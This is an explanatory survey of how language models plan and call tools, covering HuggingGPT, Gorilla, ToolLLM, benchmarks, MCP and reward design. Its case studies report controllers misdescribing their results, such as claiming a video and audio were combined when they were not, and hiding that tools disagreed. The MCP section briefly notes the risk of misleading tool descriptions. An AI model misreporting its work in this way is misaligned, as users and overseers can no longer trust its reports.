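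Download counts also reflect more than people's preferences, because they include automatic retrievals by software. A system like HuggingGPT can itself raise a top-ranked model's count by fetching it. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 66,909 of the 2.67 million public models they counted on Hugging Face in February 2026. The rank correlation between downloads and users' likes was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The most downloaded models also had longer model cards, with a median of 451 words compared with 234 for unpopular ones. Ranking by downloads therefore tends to favor well-documented models, though the study can't show whether good documentation attracts users or popularity leads to better documentation.

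A long model card may still contain little that helps the controller choose. One description in HuggingGPT's task list begins "If you already know T5, FLAN-T5 is just better at everything", which promotes the model more than it describes it. In one of the paper's case studies, one reason the controller gave for choosing an object detector was that it had the most downloads. HuggingGPT had already used downloads to make the shortlist, so the description added little to the decision in that case.

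*HugSelect* (2026) scores models on their metadata, features extracted from their cards and community feedback, and shows how much each criterion contributed. In 44 test cases, its recommendations were about as good as those of commercial language models. Leaving out the card features or the feedback made the recommendations worse, which suggests that metadata such as download counts is not enough by itself.

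### Planning before any tool has run

Once HuggingGPT's controller has written the plan, it can't change the plan or choose the next tool based on what an earlier tool finds. If the pose detector finds no person in the picture, for example, HuggingGPT still goes on to the second task with whatever the detector returned, because the controller receives the results only when it writes the response. A step-by-step controller could check the picture with a captioning tool and ask the user for a different picture.

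Shen and colleagues compare HuggingGPT with AutoGPT and similar programs of early 2023, which generated one task after another. These programs needed a huge number of calls to the language model, and a single wrong step could send them into an endless loop. HuggingGPT plans the whole task in one call, but nothing guarantees that every step is correct or that the plan is the best one. The researchers thought it difficult to say which approach was better.

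Guides for developers still describe much the same trade-off. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends planning first for well-defined tasks with known tools, and deciding step by step when each result determines what to do next. It also describes a hybrid that sets a rough overall plan and works through each part step by step. *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) notes that fixed actions are simpler to run but limit correction along the way.

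A person can also review a complete plan before it runs, though HuggingGPT doesn't use this advantage. *Osprey* (2025), a system for controlling particle accelerators, writes out every step in advance so that an operator can approve, edit or reject the plan. This review matters much more for an accelerator than for a picture of a girl reading, because some of the accelerator's actions are costly or irreversible.

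*m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two strategies directly by giving ten language models 882 requests that each required one to three of 33 tools. All ten chose tools more accurately when they planned everything first. On a score from 0 to 100 for connecting the right tools in the right order, GPT-3.5 rose from 31.4 to 69.5 and GPT-4 from 73.7 to 78.8. The main reason was that models working step by step often ended the task after a message that a tool had run successfully, even if part of the request was still undone.

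This result favors HuggingGPT's design, but with two reservations. The gap was smaller for stronger models, so the weakness of step-by-step planning may lie more in the models of the time than in the strategy. The researchers also built each request from a fixed sequence of tools, so no request required a choice based on an earlier result, which is where step-by-step planning is most useful.

Ma and colleagues also let the models revise their plans after an error message. This made most models' plans much more likely to run, but the models sometimes chose tools slightly less well because they changed steps that had been correct. An error message can help a model fix a plan that fails to run, but it doesn't show whether the tool was right for the request.

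### Errors in the case studies

The HuggingGPT paper prints the plans and tool results behind several conversations, so readers can check the responses. In one, a user asks for an edge image of a photo, and then for a new picture based on that edge image and the words "a photo of a zoo". The plan for the second request contains the right type of task but passes it the original photo instead of the edge image. The tool accepts the file and returns a picture, so no error appears. The controller's response then misdescribes the request as one for an edge image of a zoo.

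In another conversation, the user asks for a dubbed video of an astronaut. The plan has one task that generates the video and another that generates speech, but none that joins them, so the tools return two separate files. But the response states that the system combined the video and the audio, a case of tool hallucination.

A third example shows the benefit of using several tools on one picture. Asked what an animal is and what it is doing, the controller called an image classifier, a question-answering model and a captioning model. The classifier returned "tiger" with a score of 0.886, while the captioner described a brown and white striped zebra lying on a rock. The controller answered that the animal was a tiger, lying down, and left out the zebra. That was probably the right choice, but the user would not learn that the tools disagreed. The controller also reported 77.8% confidence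 that the animal was lying down, although that answer scored 73.9% and "sitting" scored higher.

### The evaluations of 2023

Shen and colleagues tested planning on 3,497 requests, using plans written by GPT-4 as the reference. They compared only the types of task, not the arguments, so the plan with the wrong input for the zoo picture would have counted as correct. On requests that needed a single task, GPT-3.5 agreed with the reference 52.6% of the time, compared with 23.9% for Vicuna and 6.5% for Alpaca, two openly available models with 7 billion weights each.

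For a more reliable test, experts wrote plans for 46 complex requests. In 24 of these, the tasks follow one another in a line. The other 22 have graph-shaped plans, in which tasks can branch and join, for example to compare several pictures. The table gives the percentage of correct plans:

| Controller | Sequential plans | Graph-shaped plans |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | 0 | 4.17 |
| Vicuna 7B | 7.45 | 10.12 |
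| GPT-3.5 | 18.18 | 20.83 |
| GPT-4 | 41.36 | 58.33 |

With so few requests, each of GPT-4's scores has a standard error of about 10 points, so the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's lead over the small models is much clearer. The results also cast doubt on the larger test, because GPT-4 wrote the reference plans for that test but disagreed with the experts on roughly half of the complex requests here. Some of its plans may have been acceptable alternatives, but agreement with GPT-4 is still a weak standard of correctness.

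When the examples in the prompt covered ten types of task instead of two, GPT-3.5's accuracy on single tasks rose from 43.3% to 52.8%, while GPT-4's rose only from 65.6% to 67.5%. Adding more than four examples made little further difference.

In the last test, three experts judged the whole process on 130 new requests. They asked whether the plan and the chosen models could run (the "passing rate"), whether they made sense for the request ("rationality"), and whether the final result satisfied the user. All figures are percentages:

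| Judgment | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna 13B | Alpaca 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan can run | 91.22 | 79.41 | 51.04 |
| Plan is rational | 78.47 | 58.41 | 32.17 |
| Chosen models can run | 93.89 | – | – |
| Model choice is rational | 84.29 | – | – |
| Final result satisfies the user | 63.08 | 15.64 | 6.92 |

The share of GPT-3.5's plans that could run was 12.75 percentage points higher than the share that were rational, so at least 12.75% of its plans would have run without an error but done something unsuitable. A system that checked only for error messages would have missed them.

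The 63.08% success rate may overstate how well HuggingGPT would handle ordinary requests. The experts picked three to five task types that HuggingGPT supports, then wrote each request to need them. Real users would also ask for things that no available tool can do, or leave out details that the plan requires.

The paper lists four limitations. The plan depends heavily on the language model and is not guaranteed to be feasible or optimal. The system is slow because it calls the language model repeatedly. If it makes one selection call per task, a plan with six tasks takes eight calls, because planning and writing the response take one each. The input limit restricts how many model descriptions fit into a prompt, and the researchers considered even 32,000 tokens too few for connecting many models. The output is also unstable, and a response in the wrong format can interrupt the program. To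 reduce this risk, the researchers always used the most likely next token and slightly raised the probability of characters that JSON needs, such as braces.

Shen and colleagues also pointed out that no existing language model had been designed specifically for task planning. Later projects trained a controller for this job.

### How errors compound

A request succeeds only if every stage does. If the stages succeed independently with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the probability of overall success is their product:

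P(success) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ

For GPT-3.5, the share of rational plans multiplied by the share of rational model choices is about 0.66 (0.7847 × 0.8429). The observed success rate is slightly lower, at 0.63, and errors in running the models or writing the response could explain the difference.

The close match doesn't prove that the two stages fail independently. If both percentages refer to the same requests, the share with both a rational plan and a rational model choice could be anywhere from 62.8% to 78.5%. The lower figure applies if no request has both kinds of failure, and the higher one if every request with a bad model choice also has a bad plan. The overall success rate of 63.08% rules out only the bottom of this range, because a request can still fail at a later stage. Finding the actual share would require the results for each request.

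The formula still shows why long plans are difficult. If each of ten independent steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. For all ten to succeed 90% of the time, each step must succeed about 99% of the time.

Detecting errors changes this considerably. Suppose the software notices every failed step and repeats it once, and the second attempt also succeeds 95% of the time. The success rate per step rises to 99.75%, and the rate for ten steps to about 97.5%. But the software can repeat a step only if something reveals the failure. Otherwise the error passes into the next step, as the wrong input for the zoo picture did.

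### TaskBench

In November 2023, the HuggingGPT group published *TaskBench* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), a much larger test of planning. It scores the choice of tools, the links between tasks, and the arguments given to each tool. Its 17,331 requests cover three areas: Hugging Face models, tools for editing media, and everyday services such as shopping and travel.

To save labor, the team started with plans and generated requests to match, rather than writing thousands of requests and working out the right plan for each. They first drew a graph of the available tools. For the Hugging Face and media tools, a link means that one tool can use the other's output, as when a translator accepts text from a captioner. The software picked a small part of this graph, such as a single tool, a chain or a branching structure. GPT-4 then wrote a request that would need exactly those tools and filled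 in the arguments. Automatic checks and human reviewers removed many of the faulty examples.

The team calls this method back-instruct. In a sample of 50 requests, experts rated its results 3.89 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 2.18 when GPT-4 chose the tools itself. But the team found faults in 18 of 148 examples it checked by hand (about 12%), including impossible requests and incorrect links.

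The next table shows the scores on the Hugging Face tools. They are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's predictions that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Tools | Links between tools | Argument names | Argument values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.5 | 54.7 | 77.3 | 60.9 |
| Claude 2 | 79.0 | 43.5 | 63.0 | 43.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 76.6 | 43.5 | 67.1 | 48.5 |
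| GPT-3.5 | 69.5 | 33.4 | 55.9 | 36.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.0 | 21.9 | 42.4 | 23.4 |

Every model was much better at choosing tools than at connecting them. GPT-3.5 came within 12 points of GPT-4 on choosing tools, but was more than 20 points behind on the links between them and on argument values. HuggingGPT's original test, which ignored arguments, would have missed much of this difference. In one example, GPT-3.5 left out the tool that downloads an audio file and passed the web address directly to the tool that removes noise.

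Shen and colleagues also measured how often GPT-4 got an entire plan right, meaning all the tools and all the links. This makes it possible to compare the arithmetic of compounding with real results. The last two columns are calculations for a constant success rate per tool:

| Tools in the plan | Requests | Whole plan correct | If each tool succeeded 96.16% of the time | If each tool succeeded 85% of the time |
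|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,059 | 96.16% | 96% | 85% |
| 2 | 278 | 84.53% | 92% | 72% |
| 3 | 1,313 | 60.39% | 89% | 61% |
| 5 | 731 | 41.58% | 82% | 44% |
| 8 | 60 | 25.00% | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 64 | 31.25% | 68% | 20% |

GPT-4 almost always chose the right tool when a request needed only one. At the same success rate per tool, it would have got 73% of the eight-tool plans right, but it got only 25%. Its results on plans with three, five and eight tools fit a rate of about 85% per tool well. Longer plans therefore add difficulties that don't show up when each tool is tested by itself, such as deciding how many tools to use and how to connect them.

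Some of the decline may come from the test itself. A plan counts as wrong if it differs from the reference in any way, even if it would also satisfy the user, and longer plans allow more such alternatives. Longer reference plans probably also contain more errors. The rise from eight to ten tools is likely due to chance, given the small number of requests.

TaskBench also evaluates plans without running any tools. Ma and colleagues criticized it for using invented file names and lacking working tools, so they included real inputs and executable tools in their own benchmark. TaskBench's scores measure only the controller's part of the work, and a correct plan can still fail because a model returns a wrong caption or a poor picture.

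### Hugging Face's own tool interfaces

Hugging Face soon offered a similar feature in its main software library. Willison (2023) described it in *Hugging Face Transformers Agent* on 10 May 2023, about six weeks after the HuggingGPT paper appeared. A user could ask in plain language for a picture of the sea and then for an island to be added to it, and a language model would turn each request into calls to Hugging Face models.

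Unlike HuggingGPT, this agent wrote program code instead of a list of tasks, much as ViperGPT did, according to the release notes copied in *pypi transformers 4.29.0*. It also used predefined tools, so the developers had already chosen suitable models and the agent didn't need to rank uploads by downloads. Users could add their own tools. The predefined set avoided many bad uploads, but Hugging Face's *Custom Tools and Prompts* still called the interface experimental and warned that results could vary because the underlying models might change.

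Hugging Face's later interface lets other companies' assistants use the library through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI assistants to outside tools. The company lists ChatGPT, Claude Desktop and the code editor Cursor among the programs that can connect. The assistant can search for models, datasets and papers, and run Spaces, small applications that community members host on the site. Hugging Face's *MCP Course documentation* presents the combination of built-in search tools and community tools as the service's main advantage.

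A Space is often easier for an assistant to use than a bare model, because its creator has already written the code that loads the model and handles the input. Users can also choose which tools and Spaces to offer their assistant, according to Glama's *Hugging Face MCP Server*, so people make some of the choices that HuggingGPT left to download counts and a language model. But an assistant searching the library for an unfamiliar tool still has to rely largely on the uploader's description.

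## Gorilla and ToolLLM: training on the documentation and calls of real APIs

Toolformer worked with five tools and Visual ChatGPT with 22. HuggingGPT could draw on a whole library of models, but its controller received only a few popular ones for each task. Later in 2023, Gorilla trained a language model to use more than 1,600 tools, and ToolLLM trained one to use more than 16,000. These tools were APIs (application programming interfaces), which are fixed ways for one program to request something from another, such as a weather forecast or an image classifier.

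Toolformer learned from ordinary web text into which it had inserted API calls itself. Gorilla and ToolLLM instead learned from instructions paired with the API calls that carry them out, and a stronger model helped write these pairs.

### How Gorilla's data was built

*Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaMA, an openly available Meta model with 7 billion weights, to write calls that load machine learning models from three public libraries: Hugging Face, Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub. Hugging Face hosted about 204,000 models at the time, many with poor descriptions, so the team took the 20 most downloaded in each category. Adding the usable models from the other two libraries brought the total to 1,645 APIs. Gorilla therefore favored popular models, as HuggingGPT did, but the team selected them once, before training.

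The team converted each model's description into a record with fixed fields, including its function, the exact call, the arguments, example code and reported performance. GPT-4 read each record and wrote ten requests that the API could satisfy, without naming the API or hinting at it. The team wrote only 18 example pairs by hand, the same number as in Toolformer's five prompts.

The researchers trained two versions of Gorilla. The first learned from requests and API calls alone. For the second, each request also included the correct API's documentation and an instruction to use it for reference. When a user makes a new request, a search program called a retriever has to find the documentation.

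### Invented APIs and wrong choices

Patil and colleagues checked each call by comparing its structure with their database of APIs. Running the generated code would not easily show whether the language model had chosen a suitable API, because more than 40 models in the collection can classify images. Software parses the call into a syntax tree, which represents the function and its arguments as branches, and looks for a matching API in the database. For a call that loads an image classifier from Torch Hub, for example, the function `torch.hub.load`, the repository `pytorch/vision` and the model `densenet121` must all match. The check ignores the optional argument `pretrained=True`.

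If the call matches nothing in the database, the model has invented an API, which is a form of tool hallucination. If it matches an API that doesn't suit the request, the model has chosen the wrong one. As with Visual ChatGPT's tools, a call to an invented API usually causes an error, while a call to the wrong API can run normally.

The next table gives the percentage of correct calls for TensorFlow Hub. BM25 is a standard method of keyword search, and GPT-Index uses an OpenAI model to find the documentation. In the last row, the prompt contains the correct documentation.

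| Documentation in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gorilla trained without documentation | Gorilla trained with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 18.2 | 83.8 | 0 |
| Found by BM25 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 34.3 | 41.9 |
| Found by GPT-Index | 65.6 | 43.9 | 52.4 | 65.0 |
| Correct | 95.0 | 55.9 | 82.9 | 94.2 |

The version of Gorilla trained without documentation had memorized the APIs, and giving it the correct documentation page didn't improve its score. The version trained with documentation had learned to read the call from the page, and it made up every call when it had no page.

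Gorilla's large lead without documentation is less impressive because most of the tested APIs probably also appeared in its training data. The team split the pairs of requests and APIs into training and test sets, with about ten requests per API. GPT-3.5 had no such training, yet with the correct documentation it scored slightly higher than Gorilla. GPT-4 did much worse because it invented 38% of its calls even with the correct page in the prompt.

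Poor retrieval can be worse than no retrieval. On Torch Hub, BM25 retrieval reduced GPT-3.5's invented calls from 18.8% to 7.0% but raised its wrong API choices from 32.8% to 54.8%, so the share of correct calls fell by 10 points. Software is less likely to catch a call to the wrong API than a call to one that doesn't exist.

Training with documentation lets the model adapt when an API changes. Patil and colleagues gave examples of this but did not measure how often it works. In one example, they changed the documentation from one version of an image model to another, and Gorilla changed its call to match. Such a model would presumably also follow documentation that was out of date or false.

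Some requests specified a minimum accuracy, such as at least 80% for an image classifier on a standard test. When given the correct documentation, Gorilla met the requirement in 67.6% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 69.0%. The accuracy figures for the requested models came from their own descriptions, so this test too relied on the documentation.

### ToolLLM's 16,464 APIs

Gorilla writes a single call and never receives the result. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) wanted a model that could make several calls and use each response to decide on the next. They collected APIs from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers offer services in areas such as weather, sports and finance. One service often includes several APIs.

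ToolLLM started with 53,190 APIs and kept 16,464, or 31%, after calling each one and removing those that did not work, responded slowly, or returned error messages or the source code of a web page. Without this filtering, much of the training data would have been useless. But the model therefore learned from tools that had recently worked when tested, and had less practice with broken ones. Later experiments test this weakness directly by injecting faults into tools.

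Software picked a few APIs, and ChatGPT wrote requests that would need them. *TaskBench* later also chose the tools first and then generated the requests. When a request needed several services, ToolLLM's software took two to five from the same category or collection, because a random mixture seldom fits into one natural request. The results could still be contrived. One example in the team's prompt combines basketball news, cat facts and hotels, for a user who wants to name a kitten after Kobe and hold a party for it in Houston.

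ToolLLM generated nearly 200,000 requests and had ChatGPT try to carry them out with live API calls. It kept 126,486 successful solutions, each with its full sequence of calls and responses, in a dataset called ToolBench. It then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on these solutions to create ToolLLaMA.

### Searching over alternative sequences of calls

ReAct follows a single sequence of thoughts and actions, so an early mistake can affect everything after it. Even GPT-4 often failed to find a working solution this way. ToolLLM therefore lets the model turn back:

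1. The model writes a thought and a call, and the software runs the call and returns the response.
2. The model either continues from the response or calls a special function to give up on this branch.
3. If it gives up, the software goes back to an earlier point, lists what the model has already tried there, and asks for something different.
4. The search ends when a branch reaches a final answer.

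This is a depth-first search because it follows one branch to its end before starting another. A classical version would generate several possible calls at each step and rank them. Qin and colleagues found that the first call was usually the best, so they left out the ranking, which would have required many more requests to ChatGPT.

With ChatGPT as the model, ReAct completed 35.3% of the requests. Repeating ReAct until it had used the same budget as the search raised this to 44.5%, but the search completed 63.8%, so its gain did not come only from extra attempts. The search's lead over repeated ReAct was largest on requests that combined services from the same collection, where it completed 62.8% and repeated ReAct completed 34.6%.

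During the search, the model turns back only if a response seems unhelpful, so it has no reason to abandon a branch after a wrong but plausible result. By the time it does abandon a branch, the software has already run the calls on it. This is harmless if the calls look up the weather, but a hotel booking or a sent email would need to be undone.

### The retriever and the automatic judge

A prompt cannot hold 16,464 API descriptions, so ToolLLM has a retriever that suggests five. The retriever is a small neural network that converts the request and each API's documentation into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and ranks the APIs by how similar their embeddings are to the request's. The team trained it on requests paired with the APIs they were written for. It scored 84.9 out of 100 on a ranking measure that is higher when relevant APIs appear near the top, compared with 45.4 for OpenAI's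 general-purpose embedding model and 17.0 for keyword search.

ToolLLM used ChatGPT to judge whether each attempt at a test request passed, and which of two attempts was better. Preparing a fixed answer for every request was impossible because live APIs return different results over time and many sequences of calls can work. In a sample, ChatGPT agreed with people on 87.1% of the pass decisions and 80.3% of the comparisons.

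A model can pass without giving the user an answer if it tries every API, gets nothing useful and gives up, or if it declines a request that the judge considers impossible.

By this measure, ToolLLaMA with search passed 66.7% of the tests, about as many as ChatGPT (64.8%) and slightly fewer than GPT-4 (71.1%). Vicuna and Alpaca, which had been fine-tuned for conversation, passed none. ToolLLaMA did about as well with APIs suggested by the retriever as with those chosen for each request.

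ToolLLaMA also handled unfamiliar APIs. Among requests that needed only one service, it passed 57.0% when the service had appeared in training and 61.0% when it had not. It had no training on the APIs in Gorilla's test, but with the correct documentation in the prompt, it wrote 86% to 89% of the calls correctly, depending on the library, compared with 89% to 94% for Gorilla. Both results suggest that ToolLLaMA had learned to work from documentation rather than just memorizing its training APIs.

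### StableToolBench: when the APIs disappear

Many of the APIs that passed ToolLLM's inspection soon became unavailable. In early 2024, *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) called ToolBench's APIs again and found that only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. Most of the others failed because the API was no longer available, and some because the user lacked authorization. *StableToolBench* also repeated four of the original tests and got lower scores than the published ones on all four.

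The judge was unreliable too. Guo and colleagues ran ChatGPT on the same 200 requests several times, with and without search. Whether a request can be solved should not depend on the method, but the judge labeled 168 requests solvable after the first run without search and only 116 after the first run with it. Requests labeled unsolvable normally count as passes, so the pass rate rose from 33.0% to 50.5% with search, even though the number of requests the judge marked as solved fell from 19 to 17.

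People who checked samples of GPT-3.5's decisions found it was right about 65% of the time on whether a task was solvable, 68% on whether an answer solved it, and 56% on which of two answers was better. Qin and colleagues had reported much higher agreement, though on different samples.

StableToolBench uses ToolBench's requests but replaces the live services with a virtual server. When a model makes a call, the server first looks for a stored response to the same call, then tries the real API. If both fail, GPT-4 Turbo generates a response from the documentation and up to five stored examples. Three language models voted on which requests were solvable, leaving 765 of 1,100. GPT-4 Turbo also took over judging the answers, but it was still wrong about roughly a quarter of those in the human check.

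| Model | ToolBench, no search | ToolBench, search | StableToolBench, no search | StableToolBench, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40.2 | 64.8 | 46.6 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4 | 57.2 | 71.1 | 48.2 | 58.5 |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0 | 66.7 | 33.9 | 46.6 |

Search still had an advantage in the stricter test, but ToolLLaMA no longer matched ChatGPT, scoring 16 points lower. The change in tools and requests may explain some of the difference, but the original claim that the two models were equal depended heavily on a weak judge.

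The virtual server made the scores stable. When the researchers switched off half of the working tools, scores on live APIs fell considerably, while scores with the virtual server stayed within their normal variation. In a sample of 50 invented responses, a human reviewer considered 90% reasonable according to the documentation, and people who compared 70 invented responses with real ones often couldn't tell them apart.

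However, a convincing response need not be true. Guo and colleagues explain that if a user asks about today's weather, the simulator only has to produce a reasonable temperature. A model can therefore earn full credit for passing on a false temperature. This is acceptable in a test of whether the model can choose an API and fill in its inputs, but such a test doesn't measure whether the answer is right. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) takes the approach further by training models on ToolBench's tools while a model with 8 billion weights simulates every response.

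### Function calling and what a schema guarantees

ToolLLM built its training data using function calling, then a new feature of ChatGPT. A developer gives the model a list of functions in a dedicated field, and the model can reply with a structured call instead of ordinary text. Visual ChatGPT had needed its own text format for calls and a pattern to recognize them. With function calling, the company that makes the model trains it on a standard format, so the developer only has to describe the functions.

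Each description includes a schema, a machine-readable definition of the function's inputs that specifies their names, their types and which of them are required. Suppose that the calculator in the earlier example of 400 out of 1,400 people is a function called `divide`, which requires a numerator and a denominator:

| What happens | Does the schema reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The model leaves out the denominator | Yes, a required input is missing |
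| The model writes "four hundred" as the numerator | Yes, the input has the wrong type |
| The model writes 1400 / 400 | No, both inputs are numbers |
| A broken calculator returns 0.59 | No, the call was valid |

Software that enforces a schema can guarantee the form of a call, but not that the call suits the request or that the result is true. An output schema wouldn't catch a false result of 0.59, because 0.59 is a valid number.

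### The Model Context Protocol

Function calling standardized how a model requests a tool, but developers still had to connect each application to each service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published as an open standard in November 2024, standardizes these connections. Hugging Face uses it to open its library to AI assistants. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) describes the protocol's parts. A server offers tools, and an AI application, called the host, connects to each server through a component called a client. The client gets the server's list of tools, and the host passes the list to the model. When the model writes a call, the client sends it to the server and returns the result.

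Each entry in the list has a name, a plain-language description and a schema for the inputs. According to *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of MCP servers, the model reads these descriptions as trusted context before it writes a call. HuggingGPT similarly relied on uploaders' descriptions, but MCP tools can also read private files or change a database, so a misleading description can do more damage.

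MCP now has support from competing companies. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, looks after the standard, according to TFiR's *Model Context Protocol Goes Stateless for Enterprise AI*. The main change in the fifth version, released on 28 July 2026, is that servers no longer have to keep track of a session, because every request carries the information needed to answer it. This makes it easier to spread requests over many machines. Google worked on the change with Hugging Face and others, as its *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* (2026) describes. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of the standard's development kits at more than 400 million a month, four times the number at the start of the year.

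Far more tools are available now. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collected 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces, about 80 times the number of APIs in ToolBench. A common format makes it easier to connect to tools, but many published servers need repairs before they work. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) cites an effort that collected 64,611 servers and used AI agents to repair them, after which 37,288 ran well enough to test.

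### How well current models use tools

Gorilla's syntax check became the basis of a widely used test, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which the same research group maintains. The check compares the structure of calls, which avoids running thousands of tools. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, explain that no standard test had existed because it is hard to judge whether a call is valid and to collect realistic functions. Willison (2024) noted in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* that the group's own Gorilla model was the only non-proprietary one in the top ten in March 2024.

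The current version, BFCL V4, gives single calls much less weight. Web search and memory tasks make up 40% of the score and conversations with several turns another 30%. These are some of the results that LLM Reference's *BFCL* copied from the official board, which the Berkeley group last updated on 12 April 2026:

| Model | Overall | Single calls (curated) | Several turns | Web search | Memory |
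|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 72.4 | 87.6 | 68.0 | 77.5 | 55.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 69.6 | 88.3 | 58.9 | 82.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.9 | 81.9 | 28.1 | 75.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 52.2 | 90.3 | 44.6 | 50.5 | 19.4 |

All four models write single calls well, but the one that scores best on them has the lowest overall score. The harder problem is now keeping track of a longer task.

Small differences in score on this leaderboard mean little. *MAVEN* (2026) argues that a syntax check may miss whether a call makes sense for the request. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* cites a study of four families of tool-calling tests, including BFCL V4, in which automatic grading disagreed with human judgment in 18.5% of cases. Repeated runs of one setup differed by up to 18.9 points.

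*MCP-Atlas* (2026) tests models on 1,000 tasks with 36 real MCP servers and 220 tools. The requests don't name the tools, most tasks need three to six calls, and in about a third of the tasks the next step depends on an earlier result. For each task, the model can choose from 10 to 25 tools, some of which are plausible but unnecessary. Another language model compares the final answer with a list of correct claims, and the answer passes if it earns at least 75% of the points for those claims.

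By late October 2026, the best models passed most of the tasks. Scale AI, which runs the test, listed Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%, each give or take about two points. OpenAI's older o3-pro scored 44.5%. In Scale AI's *Open Sourcing MCP Atlas*, which used an earlier scoring method, GPT-4o had passed only 7.2% of the tasks. The new method explains a small part of the progress, since it raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 62.3% to 69.8%.

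Scale AI also analyzed the failures, mostly those of earlier models. On average, the model called no tool in 36.0% of the failed tasks and stopped before finishing in 25.8%. It chose the right tool but gave it wrong or incomplete inputs in 14.2%, and drew a wrong conclusion from correct steps in 8.5%. Checking calls against a schema could have caught only some of the faulty inputs and none of the other failures.

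The test runs its servers in isolated environments with fixed data, and since April 2026 its software has retried calls that fail because of a temporary error. These measures avoid the instability that made ToolBench's scores hard to reproduce, but they also mean a high score gives little information about how a model would handle a faulty tool.

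## Learning to use tools from rewards

Gorilla and ToolLLaMA learned by imitating example calls. ToolsRL and Tool-to-Self instead applied reinforcement learning to image tools, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Each attempt is a whole sequence of reasoning and tool calls, and training makes the sequences that earn high rewards more likely.

Toolformer's training signal was whether a tool's result made the next words of an existing web page easier to predict. A reward measures whether the model succeeded at a task, so it can teach skills that Toolformer's data could not, such as passing one result to the next call or trying a second search after a poor one. But someone has to supply the tasks and a way to score them. TALM and the Llama 3 experiments of Luo and colleagues also judged attempts by success but fine-tuned only on the successful ones, whereas reinforcement learning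 also makes unsuccessful attempts less likely.

### From a reward to a change in the model

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same task with each other. If attempt i earns the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model tries a question four times and gets it right once. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the successful attempt an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempt and lowers the probability of those in the others, with a limit on how far one update can go.

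If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *ToolVision* (2026), a study of models with image tools, points out that a tool can make some questions solvable that a model otherwise always gets wrong, so ordinary training can miss cases where tools would help.

An outcome reward also gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. When an attempt ends in the right answer, training makes any pointless tool calls in it more likely, along with the useful steps.

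### ToolRL: partial credit for a call

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, considered this too coarse for tasks with several tools and many inputs. They compared the model's calls with reference calls and gave partial credit:

correctness = 6 · (name score + argument-name score + value score) / maximum − 3

The name score is the overlap, from 0 to 1, between the tools the model called and those in the reference. The argument-name score measures the same overlap for the argument names in each reference call, and the value score is the number of argument values that match exactly. The combined score lies between −3 and 3, and a correct output format adds 1.

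The next table applies the formula to the earlier example of 400 out of 1,400 people. The reference call is `divide` with a numerator of 400 and a denominator of 1,400, so the maximum is 4. The last column shows an all-or-nothing reward for the same calls.

| The model's call | Name | Argument names | Values | ToolRL's correctness reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `divide`, 400 and 1,400 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
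| `divide`, numbers swapped | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `divide`, denominator missing | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| `simplify_fraction`, 400 and 1,400 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Partial credit lets a model learn from a group in which no call is perfect, because some attempts still score higher than others. But in the last row, a call to the wrong tool scores higher than a call to the right tool with its numbers swapped, because the two tools happen to take the same arguments. *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) identified this problem and proposed giving credit for arguments only when the tool is right.

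They also compared the rewards directly by training Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion weights, on the 4,000 examples that ToolRL used. API-Bank tests tool calls in conversations, and BFCL V3 is an earlier version of the Berkeley leaderboard.

| Training | API-Bank | BFCL V3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 42.0 |
| Fine-tuning on the reference calls | 47.1 | 36.5 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 60.5 | 53.9 |
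| ToolRL's reward | 64.3 | 57.7 |
| Credit for arguments only with the right tool | 66.7 | 59.6 |

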